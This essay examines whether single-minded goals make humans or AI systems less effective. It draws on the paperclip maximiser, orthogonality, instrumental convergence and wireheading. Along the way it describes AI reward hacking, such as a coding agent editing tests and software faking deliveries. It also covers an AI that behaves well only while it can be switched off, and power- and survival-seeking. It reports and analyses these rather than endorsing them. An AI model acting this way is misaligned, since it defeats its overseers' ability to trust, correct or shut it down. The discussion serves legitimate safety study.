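# Do fixated goals limit real-world effectiveness in humans and machines?

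## What a fixated goal is and how effectiveness is judged

A fixated goal is one that an agent pursues single-mindedly and will not readily reconsider. The agent may be a climber set on one summit, a hospital whose managers watch one waiting-time figure, or software that maximises one score. The question is whether such pursuit makes an agent less effective in the real world, and whether an AI system with a narrow goal would therefore limit its own effectiveness.

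Much of the interest in fixated goals comes from a thought experiment in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

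The story needs a machine that is both single-minded and extremely capable. If single-mindedness always does serious damage to competence, the machine stalls long before it builds the factories, and people have less to fear from a narrow-goal AI than the story suggests. If it does no such damage, nobody can count on obsession as a built-in brake. An agent is *self-limiting* if its goal, or its way of pursuing the goal, caps how much it can achieve. (The cap might also sit too high to be much comfort. An agent that does worse than it could have done may still do a great deal.)

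### What "fixated" can mean

"Fixated" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to switch between them mid-argument. A goal is *narrow* if it counts one feature of the outcome and ignores the rest. It is *fixed* if the agent does not revise it, whatever the agent learns. The pursuit of a goal is *rigid* if the agent sticks to one plan, method or reading of the situation after the evidence has turned against it.

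A courier firm whose owner tells it to minimise delivery time has a narrow goal, because it counts minutes but not broken parcels, fuel bills or drivers' injuries. But the managers may hold that goal quite loosely. Their dispatchers reroute the vans every hour as the traffic changes and switch to bicycles in the city centre. In the spring, after a run of complaints about breakages, the owner replaces the goal with minimising cost per parcel. The firm has had only one measure to minimise at any time, but nobody has clung to a goal or a method.

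The founder could instead write into the firm's charter that managers must weigh speed against price, the condition of the parcels and the safety of the drivers, and that nobody may ever amend this. The goal would then be fixed without being narrow, and the managers could still change the routes, the vehicles or the whole business model as they learn.

Rigid pursuit can also occur by itself. A delivery company might have a broad goal that its managers review every year with an open mind, while its dispatchers still send every van round the ring road because that was the fastest route when they first planned the routes. They keep doing so through four months of roadworks, despite the drivers' complaints. The parcels arrive late because of how the dispatchers pursue the goal, although the goal itself is sound.

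The paperclip machine has a narrow, fixed goal, but nothing in the story makes its pursuit of that goal rigid. Bostrom (2012) gave a reason to expect the opposite in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has reason to protect them from change. This reasoning does not apply to its plans, and an intelligent agent will routinely want to change its subgoals as new information comes in. A study of people who cling to a failing plan therefore bears on the paperclip machine only if narrow or fixed goals tend to *cause* rigid pursuit. They may well do so. For example, a dispatcher who looks only at minutes could easily stop reading the drivers' complaints, including the ones about roadworks. But that link has to be shown, and using "fixated" to mean narrow, fixed and rigidly pursued makes it too easy to assume.

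Goals can also be more or less fixed. Bostrom listed circumstances in which even a calculating agent would rewrite its own goals. For example, if potential partners can see what an agent wants, it may do better by coming to value keeping promises for its own sake, because otherwise they will not trust it with a deal. People change their goals more casually than that. Someone deciding to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake one day, without feeling that love yet. A goal that an agent keeps "whatever it learns" is therefore an extreme case, and few humans hold their goals that firmly.

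Plenty of failure involves no fixation at all. A courier firm that loses parcels in a different way every day does not suffer from excessive devotion to anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate the two kinds of failure in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into a part that recurs (*bias*) and a part that varies from run to run (*variance*):

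error = bias² + variance

Their measure of incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that picks the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question every time scores 0, and the score rises as the model's errors scatter. Across the 2025 models they tested, the score rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. They concluded that future failures are less likely to look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal and more likely to look like industrial accidents. This is some evidence against picturing today's systems as machines that single-mindedly pursue a fixed goal. But the measure detects consistency, which need not come from a goal, since a model that has learned a false fact will also give the same wrong answer every time.

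### Effective by whose yardstick

We can judge how effective an agent is by its success at its own goal or by its success at what its owner or society wanted from it.

Suppose the courier firm cuts its average delivery time from 40 minutes to 25 by refusing every address outside the city centre. It has done very well by the goal it was pursuing. But its owner wanted a thriving business and treated fast delivery as a good sign of one, and the firm has now lost its suburban customers. The same conduct can be competent when judged by delivery time and incompetent when judged by what the owner wanted, without contradiction.

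Delivery time was serving here as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the owner really wanted. Proxies are hard to avoid, because what people really want is often hard to measure, and they tend to get worse when rewards hang on them. People who know that a number will decide their fate change how they produce the number. (This is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.)

English ambulance services are a real case similar to the invented one. From 1996 they had a target of reaching 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that some ambulance trusts managed only 40 per cent in 1999–2000. The government then made the target a key part of each trust's published rating, and by the end of 2002–03 even the worst trust reached nearly 70 per cent. However, there were strong allegations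 that some trusts achieved this by moving depots from the countryside into towns, which would leave rural patients waiting longer. Inspectors also found evidence that staff in a third of the trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Bevan and Hood describe such gaming as "hitting the target and missing the point". They add that nobody audited the figures systematically, so it is impossible to know how much of the improvement was real.

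Moving a depot can get ambulances to more patients within eight minutes, and it fails only by the standard of a public that also cares about villages. Editing a log, by contrast, gets nobody to a patient any sooner. It succeeds at the trust's own goal if the managers wanted a good rating, but not if they wanted fast ambulances. So even judging an agent by its own goal requires finding out what it is actually pursuing, and the official target is only a first guess.

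Public pressure sometimes forces companies to reconsider a fixed goal. DW, the German broadcaster, described a rider in Mumbai racing to meet the ten-minute deadlines of Blinkit, a grocery delivery firm, and reported riders' complaints that such deadlines put their safety at risk. Delivery times do not measure that risk. In January 2026 Blinkit and three other delivery platforms, Zepto, Zomato and Swiggy, agreed to drop their rigid timelines after India's labour minister intervened, according to Firstpost's *India pulls the brakes on 10-minute delivery by quick commerce firms* (2026). But The Wire's *Centre Asks Delivery Platforms to Drop 10 Minute Promise* noted that the firms had agreed to remove the promise from their branding, and that the government had not banned the practice. The firms could therefore stop advertising ten-minute delivery and still pursue it as a goal.

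In the paperclip story, the relevant measure of effectiveness is how well the agent achieves its own goal. Bostrom described a machine that is superb at making paperclips and catastrophic for its owners. Even extensive evidence that narrow targets disappoint the people who set them therefore does not show that the agents pursuing those targets are weak. To show that an agent is self-limiting, one needs evidence that it does badly at its own goal.

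### Goals, rewards and training

An agent wants a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* only because it helps achieve a final goal. The courier firm's owner wants fast deliveries to make a profit, and perhaps wants the profit in order to retire early. For the paperclip machine, paperclips are the final goal, while steel, electricity and a knowledge of metallurgy are instrumental. A narrow final goal can therefore come with a long and varied list of instrumental ones. When we say that a program "wants" an outcome, we mean that it steers towards that outcome from many different starting points, which doesn't imply that it has feelings.

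One way to get a program to steer is *reinforcement learning*. The program tries actions and receives a numerical *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the actions that earned more. Programmers at the courier firm might train dispatch software by deducting one point for every minute a parcel spends on the road. This reward is another proxy. The software could score well without doing what its designers wanted if it learned to mark parcels as delivered while they were still in the van. This is known as *reward hacking*, and it is the same problem as the edited ambulance log.

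A program trained with a narrow reward does not necessarily end up with a narrow goal. The reward is a number that people use during training, and the goal is whatever the finished program steers towards. Dispatch software rewarded for short delivery times might end up steering towards short times, towards a high score by any means, or towards a mix of habits that happened to raise its score during training.

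Reinforcement learning also requires *exploration*, which means trying options of uncertain value to learn about them. Suppose software has found a route that takes 20 minutes but has never tried a side road that takes either 14 minutes or 30, with even odds. For a single trip, the known route is the better bet, because the side road averages 22 minutes. Over 100 trips, it is better to try the side road first. If it is fast, the software saves 6 minutes on each trip, or 600 in all. If it is slow, the software loses 10 minutes once and goes back to the old route. The average gain from trying is half of 600 minus half of 10, or 295 minutes. The software would miss this gain if it only repeated what had worked so far, but it would keep losing time on slow roads if it never stopped experimenting. Balancing exploration against the use of known options is an old and hard problem in the field.

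The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how language models are usually trained, with reinforcement learning coming late in the process. In *pre-training*, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. With text, the model learns to predict what comes next. The result is a base model with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any particular task. In *post-training*, developers refine the base model, partly by training it further on selected examples and partly by reinforcement learning. The reward sometimes reflects which answers people prefer and sometimes depends on a check that the answer is correct, which suits mathematics and computer code. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Much of the recent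 gain in ability has come from post-training and from giving models more computing time on each problem.

The order of training matters because a language model already has a great deal of general knowledge when it starts training on a narrow reward, whereas a program that learns everything from one score has nothing else to draw on. Hägele and colleagues also point out that a language model is not an optimiser before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train it to act like one. If a language model has a fixated goal, later training probably played a large part in creating it.

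### Where opinion divides

Writers on the subject take three broad positions.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker (2019) argues that the paperclip scenario and others like it, in which an agent fixates on a goal, are "self-refuting" because the ability to choose well among conflicting goals is intelligence itself.

Having a single goal does not make an agent less competent, according to Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, which defends the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He holds that a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser would do science, or pretend to be nice, whenever that led to more paperclips.

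On this view, how much harm a fixated goal does depends on what the agent can already do, how it learns and the environment it acts in, so the same goal may severely limit one agent and do another no harm.

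## The case that a fixated agent defeats itself

Pinker argues that the paperclip story is implausible in two ways. It requires engineers gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. It also requires a machine that can work out how to rewire brains yet wrecks the world through elementary misunderstandings. The first objection is about human prudence and would apply to any dangerous machine. The second is that fixation and great ability don't go together, and several other writers have reached a similar conclusion through different arguments.

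### Balancing goals as part of intelligence

Pinker imagines an AI whose goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam, and which floods a town to do it. We would think a human engineer who did this was stupid, or worse. Pinker argues that the ability to trade goals off against each other is "not an add-on to intelligence that engineers might forget to install", and neither is the ability to work out what a speaker means from context.

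Ordinary work gives some support to the claim that a fixated agent defeats itself. A paperclip factory has to balance speed against breakages, and the price of wire against how well it bends. A manager who could consider only price would buy the cheapest wire and produce clips that snap. If a single-minded machine had the same limitation, it would be bad at making paperclips and even worse at taking over the Earth.

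But a machine with one final goal still has many instrumental goals, and these conflict constantly. Steel that goes into a new factory cannot also go into this week's clips. The machine can settle such conflicts by estimating which option yields more clips in the end, and it may be extremely good at this. But it gives no weight to the people below the dam, even though it can count them and predict that they will drown and that they would object. Knowing about other people's goals is different from caring about them. A con artist, for example, has to understand what a pensioner hopes to get from an investment for the fraud to work.

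Pinker accepts much of what this reply depends on. In his essay, he calls goals "extraneous to the intelligence", and on a Future of Life Institute podcast with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020), he agreed that what you want and how to get it are logically independent questions. He also suggested how intelligence could lead to concern for others. People who need to persuade others can't get far with "only my interests count", so argument pushes them towards impartiality. That would give a narrow agent a reason to offer fair terms for as long as it depended on others, though a good enough liar could just claim to be fair.

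Pinker's position makes more sense if he is describing AI as a product. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he told Walker that an AI system has to carry out multiple goals to be useful, and that all of them ultimately serve human needs. He compared this to the brakes on a car, which nobody thinks of as a safety feature added later, because doing what the driver wants is part of what a car is.

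The essay *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026) supports the part of Pinker's case that concerns language. Human requests always leave things out, and a competent person fills the gaps from context or asks. A related essay, *AIs as Modern Genies*, proposes measuring how far an AI agent's actions drift from what a person meant. One of its hypothetical examples is a coding agent that is told to make some software pass its tests and edits the tests instead. The user would count this as a failure, but the agent may have understood the request perfectly well, so the failure does not show that it lacks ability. Likewise, Pinker's argument as a whole gives good reason to think that an AI with a narrow goal would be a bad product, but much less reason to think that it would be bad at pursuing that goal.

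David Deutsch, the physicist in the dialogue with Pinker, argued that *fixed* goals limit the agent's own success. In 1900 nobody would have guessed that the way to generate as much electricity as people wanted lay in the properties of the uranium atom. A machine from that year that was incapable of thinking about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch thinks something similar holds for values. A creative system needs values to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, and if it cannot change those values, it will eventually run into a dead end.

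Pinker could see why such a machine's knowledge would have to be unconstrained, but not why its goals would. The uranium example seems to favour him, because someone who wants electricity and switches from steam to uranium has changed an instrumental goal and kept the final one. Deutsch needs a case in which a machine fails to get electricity *because* it keeps wanting electricity.

### A machine that cannot doubt itself

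Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, went further than Pinker and called the disaster scenarios logically incoherent. The nanny in the title is an AI whose goal is to maximise human pleasure. It puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, and continues when they protest.

Loosemore blames a particular picture of how an AI works, in which the machine stores statements about the world, derives others by logical rules, and uses a goal statement to find the action with the highest expected score. He thinks people who picture AI this way also assume, without noticing, a "doctrine of logical infallibility". Under this doctrine, the machine may attach probabilities to many things, but once its reasoning has produced a conclusion, it cannot consider that the reasoning itself might be wrong, whatever the evidence.

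A very intelligent machine would know that its abstract concepts fit the world only loosely, that new information can overturn old, and that its probabilities may be off. It would also know that limited computing power forces it to cut its searches short, so its conclusions can depend on where it happened to stop. It would therefore know that it is fallible while acting as if it were not. Loosemore expects such a machine to "blow a logical fuse" on its first day, or else to redesign itself to use what he calls *swarm relaxation*, in which many weak constraints bear on every decision and no single goal statement can override the rest. He cites the world's roughly seven billion humans as working examples of that design, and says no logic-driven system had come close to human-level intelligence.

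One can extend the objection to the machine's development. A system that misinterprets "happiness" as a forced drip should make equally serious errors about what people mean by "invoice" or "high voltage", so it would fail at ordinary tasks long before it became powerful.

The standard reply is that the nanny isn't confused. Suppose its programmers wanted people to be happy but wrote a goal that amounts to "high dopamine levels in human brains". The nanny can listen to the protests, believe them, and conclude that its programmers wrote the wrong goal. It can also accept that any of its beliefs might be wrong, including its belief that the drips will work. None of this gives it a reason to stop, because its goal is dopamine, not what the programmers intended. Similarly, a violinist whose parents wanted to raise a doctor but encouraged the wrong hobby may understand exactly how their plan went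 wrong and keep playing.

Loosemore imagines the programmers telling the nanny that a design error has made it act against their intentions, and he treats this as a perfect example of its reasoning going wrong. But the programmers made the error, and the machine reasoned correctly from a goal they did not mean to give it. It understood happiness well enough, so it need not make similar mistakes about invoices or high voltage. It may not even stand out during development, because a machine that understands its designers' goals but has different ones has good reason to behave well while they can switch it off.

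Still, Loosemore has a point about some designs. Suppose the machine's goal is to make people happy, with "happy" defined by the machine's best understanding of happiness. The protests are then evidence, and a nanny that ignored them would be making a mistake about its own goal. They would be irrelevant if the goal were a fixed formula about dopamine.

Loosemore and Yudkowsky disagree about safeguards for a similar reason. Loosemore suggests "checking code" that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky, whom he quotes at length, warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might find that rewiring their brains does this best. Loosemore finds this odd, because a machine that has to ask before it acts should ask before rewiring anybody. His objection holds if the machine must ask before every action, but not if its goal is to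 maximise approval, in which case Yudkowsky is right.

Loosemore's guess about design has held up fairly well. He noted that swarm relaxation resembles neural networks, and today's language models are neural networks. Nobody gives them a goal by writing one sentence of logic for them to execute. That makes his nanny less likely, although training could still leave a neural network pursuing a goal its developers never intended.

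The doctrine of infallibility describes rigid pursuit of a goal, and an agent that followed it would do badly even by its own standard. A nanny that could never reconsider a conclusion would keep using a drip that had stopped working. Loosemore is right about that machine, but his argument doesn't apply to a machine that has a narrow, fixed goal and can revise everything else it believes.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

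Pinker and his critics plainly mean different things by "intelligence". The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for fearing AI itself relies on two meanings of the word. They set out that case as follows:

- Premise 1: Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not control it.
- Premise 2: However intelligent an agent is, it could have any goal.
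- Conclusion: Superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity, which makes it an existential risk.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think it is true of *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding means to a given end. They think the first premise is true of *general intelligence*, which is the whole range of human mental abilities, but at a higher level. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion does not follow.

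People reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them, and act on the new ones. If intelligence means general intelligence in both cases, a mind that greatly exceeds ours should be able to do this too, so it is no longer obvious that it could keep just any goal.

Suppose instead that the agent's intelligence is instrumental. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is already superhuman at its task and threatens nobody. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could play better with more computing power, or that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask how it could come to consider such things. It would have to step outside the frame of the game, and they regard moving between frames as a feature of general intelligence. If it could do that to consider its power supply, it is unclear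 why it couldn't also consider whether winning at chess matters.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program called AlphaGo+++. People who fear such a program expect it to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. The Go program can consider the thought that killing everyone has negative utility, but if "utility" means Go wins, it is intelligent enough to see that the thought is false. Häggström compared the thought to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which also becomes harder to believe as one gets more intelligent.

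He also draws on Bostrom's point that an agent has reason to keep its current goal. If the paperclip machine considered preserving ecosystems instead, it would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would produce, so it would usually keep its own. But it would switch if switching led to more paperclips. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the machine and offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. The machine therefore rewrites its goal at once.

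Häggström suggests that human flexibility about goals may be "a symptom of the confusion that comes with the human condition" rather than a sign of greater intelligence. In his view, we don't know clearly what our final goals are, or even whether we have any. So we try one aim after another until something suits us, and other people can influence what we want fairly easily. He contrasts this with a machine that has a clear goal and cannot be distracted from it. His closest human example is a drug addict who robs his elderly mother to buy heroin.

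That comparison does little to support single-mindedness, since addicts are often bad at securing even their own long-term supply. "Confusion" may also be too harsh a word. Trying out different aims is a sensible approach for someone who doesn't yet know what they want. Whether a machine would be in the same position depends on whether it has a definite final goal. Training might instead leave it with a jumble of habits, and then it might have as much to sort out as we do.

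Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable final goal is possible. The reply would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who discovers them must act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out.

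Häggström has the stronger argument, and Müller and Cannon's own illustration helps show why. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may give up a battle to win the war. The general repeatedly changes frames while keeping the goal of winning the war.

A chess program stays within the frame of the game because it has only positions and moves to work with. A second goal, such as being kind to its opponent, would not give it any information about power supplies.

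Even if Müller and Cannon's argument about fixed goals succeeds, it doesn't show that a fixated agent does badly by its own standard. The reflective machine gives up paperclips for something it judges better, and the Go program keeps winning at Go. At most, the argument shows that a machine with general intelligence would be unlikely to stay fixated. Müller and Cannon grant that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

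### Seizing the reward signal

A machine whose only goal is reward might defeat itself, because the simplest way to get the reward may be to take control of the reward signal. It would then have no reason to do useful work. AI researchers call this *wireheading*. The software demo *AIXIjs* (2017) includes a small grid world in which one tile lets the agent set all its rewards to about 10¹⁶, far more than it could earn by following the rules.

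Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the problem in theory. They imagined a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. Suppose the highest possible reward is 1, honest work earns *r* on average, and the agent thinks that the box exists with probability *p*. Using the box is then worth at least *p*. Honest work is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even on the generous assumption that it earns the full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

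*p* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

If honest work earns 0.5, the agent switches by the time it is about 67 per cent sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, the figure is about 91 per cent, so being good at honest work delays the switch but does not prevent it.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. An agent that seeks a particular goal would fake the observations that count as reaching it, and an agent that seeks to predict its observations would make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not rely on the box, because it learns nothing from data it has made up. So whether a narrow goal leads to the short circuit depends on what the goal is.

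A wireheading machine is useless to its owner, but by its own measure it is doing perfectly, at least until someone unplugs it. Keeping the reward coming is much harder than seizing it once. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) notes that stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. How much control an agent would seek depends on how far ahead it looks, since an agent that optimizes only for the next hour has no reason to guard its reward for a century.

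Ring and Orseau reached a related result by letting the environment overwrite the agent's code, so that the agent could in effect die. In a simplified case, the ideal reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. They compare its use of the box to human drug use, but point out that it keeps its ability to reason and to receive information from the world. (They offer most of these results as arguments rather than full proofs, and their agents are idealised ones that no real computer could run.)

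Their paper also contains some of the better support for the view that fixation makes an agent worse at pursuing its own goal. They describe a world in which one particular action deletes the survival agent's program for a single step. Once the agent thinks it is likely enough to be in such a world, it never tries that action again. If the danger later passes, the agent will not find out, and it may miss information that would have helped it survive. The agent that seeks correct predictions needs to learn about the world to stay alive, but learning means meeting surprises, and every surprise counts against it. In both cases a narrow goal gives the agent a reason to stop learning, which can leave it stuck with a poor way of pursuing that goal.

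A paperclip machine need not have this problem. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent uses the delusion box because they defined its goal entirely in terms of what it observes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) explores avoiding such self-delusion by defining an agent's goal in terms of its learned model of the world. A machine whose goal is for paperclips to exist, rather than to observe a high count, gains nothing by faking the count. It has a reason to keep its sensors accurate, because a false count could lead it to make fewer paperclips.

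## The case that a single goal costs no competence

The argument that having a single goal does not reduce competence rests on two claims. The first is that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, and the second is that almost any final goal would give such an agent reason to seek the same useful means. For example, a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would value accurate sensors only because they helped it make more. The argument extends this reasoning to everything else an able agent needs, including scientific knowledge, allies and a readiness to change its plans.

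### The orthogonality thesis, weak and strong

Bostrom writes that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He means instrumental intelligence, so his claim isn't about whether a goal is wise. He allows exceptions, since a very simple mind might not have room for very complex motives, and a mind that could rewrite itself and strongly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, also excludes goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to look up each time, but a goal like making paperclips is simple enough to avoid this problem.

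Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the orthogonality thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, for any goal that an agent could feasibly work towards, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything, and that the only difficulty in pursuing the goal is the difficulty of the goal itself.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with aliens who credibly offer a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and we would still remember to eat. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as we would be if we were working for the money. He adds that this would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are,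 and if that blind spot made it worse at thinking in general.

The strong form matters for self-limitation because the weak form could be true even if every paperclip maximiser needed a thousand times more computing power than its rivals to get the same results. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point in the comments on Yudkowsky's article. He thought agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, but that this does not show they could pursue it efficiently. For example, a powerful agent might contain many internal processes and have to work constantly to stop them from promoting their own growth instead of the overall goal. An agent that let its goals drift could avoid that effort.

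Another weakness of the alien example is that people working for the aliens would still have their curiosity, their pride and their dislike of boredom, and some might be good at metallurgy because they love metals. The example shows that minds with many goals could make paperclips very well, but not that a mind with only one goal could.

### What a denier has to believe

Armstrong turns the question round and asks what someone who rejects the thesis is committed to. If there is some goal G that no highly intelligent agent could have, then he thinks all of the following must be true:

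- No efficient program with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design one.
- A human society that badly wanted to design one would also fail, even with a million years and huge resources.
- A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G itself could not do so.
- No alien society could do so either.
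- No pattern of reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient agent to pursue G.
- No evolutionary pressure could produce such an agent.

The last six follow from the first, and Armstrong includes them to show how strong a claim it is. He thinks the fourth contradicts everything we know about human nature, and the fourth does look absurd if G is making paperclips. But someone who believes that narrow minds are stunted could say that human societies succeed because the people in them are not narrow.

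Armstrong answers this doubt better with an argument about an "oracle", an AI that accurately predicts the consequences of any decision. Suppose we connect an oracle to a fairly ordinary AI with goal G. The ordinary AI uses the oracle to predict the result of each of its options and picks the one that does most for G. The combined system is then a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who denies that this could work has to believe that accurate predictions stop being available when they serve the wrong goal. The argument shows that an agent can use broad knowledge to pursue a narrow goal once that knowledge exists. It doesn't show that an agent could *acquire* such knowledge by training on a narrow goal, which experiments would have to test.

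### Possible and likely

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, though people often read it as a claim about what AI systems will probably be like. The name encourages this reading, since "orthogonal" can suggest that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated. The thesis doesn't imply that they are. Developers choose what to build, and their methods may make some goals much more common than others. Bostrom notes that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build, and Armstrong says that his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents that people could actually make. Bostrom also says that a goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to give a machine than human values, but this is a claim about likelihood and needs separate evidence.

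*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), an attack on the thesis, calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reasonable account of how animals became intelligent, and it suggests that a mind with a similar history would care about many things. It gives much less reason to think that a mind with a different history would have to care about many things, or that having a narrow goal would make a mind less able.

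Pinker called the paperclip scenario "self-refuting". One possible agent that is both single-minded and highly competent would be enough to answer him, even if such an agent were unlikely. But to predict how a particular AI system will perform, we need to know how that system works, not just that such an agent is possible.

### How one goal calls for many skills

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) made an early version of this claim, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to do things like improve themselves unless someone deliberately prevented it. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot, which needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess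 books and tutors.

A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would predict how many clips each course of action will produce and take the one with the highest expected number. Nearly all the best courses involve acquiring steel and electricity at some point, so the machine would pursue both without needing a separate desire for either. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work, compares this to air travel. Passengers buy plane tickets because they want to get somewhere, and they don't need a separate urge to buy tickets.

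Yudkowsky argues that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would study electromagnetism, even without curiosity, if that helped it make more paperclips. It would decide what to learn by estimating how many extra paperclips the knowledge is likely to bring. A critic might object that such a machine would study only paperclips and fall behind more curious rivals. Yudkowsky replies that the critic has described a better way to make paperclips, which a machine at least as good at planning as the critic would also find.

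Some knowledge would not be worth the effort of acquiring it. Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and then digests part of its brain. An agent in an equally settled position might have little use for more intelligence.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a mathematical version of the reason to keep options open. His agent maximises expected utility, and we treat its goal as random because we know nothing about what it wants. It must choose between two situations, one of which offers every prospect the other does and some more, where a "prospect" is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. The larger set is at least as good for every goal and strictly better for some, so the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends the smaller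 one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually gives the agent a larger set, because a destroyed agent has no choices left.

However, real choices usually close off some options while opening others, so one set of options rarely contains the other. Tarsney also says that treating the agent as an expected-utility maximiser is a substantive assumption.

A paperclip machine would also cooperate as long as doing so helped it make paperclips. A machine with no mines of its own needs suppliers, and suppliers tend to avoid customers who cheat them. But as Armstrong points out, an AI skilled at cooperation would stop cooperating once that no longer served its purpose. By the machine's own standard, both the cooperation and the later betrayal could be competent.

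Plans are also means to a goal. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone. Similarly, Arbital points out that a chess program will sacrifice a pawn whenever that gives it a better chance of checkmate, even though someone watching it protect its pawns might think it had a special drive to keep them.

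An agent with a fixed goal can still be flexible about its methods, because flexibility helps it reach the goal. A single fixed goal might even make an agent more willing to abandon a failing plan. A factory manager may keep a bad production line running to avoid admitting that it was a mistake. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no pride to protect, and its reputation would matter to it only if that affected how many paperclips it could make.

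### Useful to have, worth pursuing

Philosophers have challenged several steps in this argument. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, but few people try to make that much, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Likewise, if an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, it has no reason to improve its mind first, since that would delay the milk.

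Gallow also considers an agent whose desires we don't know. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave it more choices later, but he finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. This matters less for the paperclip machine, because we know its goal, and making as many clips as possible takes a lot of metal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, likewise separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goal from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if it were certain to work, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI with many values would grab all the power it could, but it hardly applies to a machine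 that values only paperclips, which has no other values to restrain it.

It is also unclear whether a rational agent would keep its goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. If so, skill at choosing means does not by itself keep a goal fixed. The argument seems more convincing when a goal lapses than when the agent deliberately deletes it, because the agent still has the goal when it decides to delete it. Either way, the argument doesn't show that a fixed goal makes an agent less capable.

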